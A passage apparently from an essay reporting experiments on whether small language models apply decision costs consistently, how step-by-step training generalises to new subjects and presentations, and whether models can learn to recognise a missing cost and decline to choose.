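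Their probabilities also moved when the costs appeared, although the evidence about the student stayed the same.

Training on worked examples helped a great deal. After learning to reason step by step, three of the larger models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions with a familiar form. The improvement carried over well to new subjects, but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When an entire type of presentation was new, models trained to answer directly still contradicted themselves in 16 to 43 per cent of decisions. On such presentations, three of the models trained to reason did worse than they had before training, when they were simply prompted to think the decision through.

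Training on a principle did not produce a system that applied it everywhere, which gives some support to the fourth step of the argument about Alex. But the models were small, and Yamin and colleagues report that leading models are already fairly coherent, so the inconsistency may disappear as systems improve. None of these experiments offered a model a tiny chance of a vast payoff, which is where coherence and good sense seem to conflict.

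The same researchers also trained models to detect when a problem left out one of the costs and to decline to choose. Before training, models that answered directly correctly identified whether a cost was missing, and which one, in only 11 to 43 per cent of cases. After training, they did so in 85 per cent or more. Developers can therefore teach a model when to stop using the formula, at least if the trigger is as clear as a missing number. They could try to teach it to do the same when a tiny probability of an enormous prize determines the answer, but they would first have to decide which probabilities were too small to act on.
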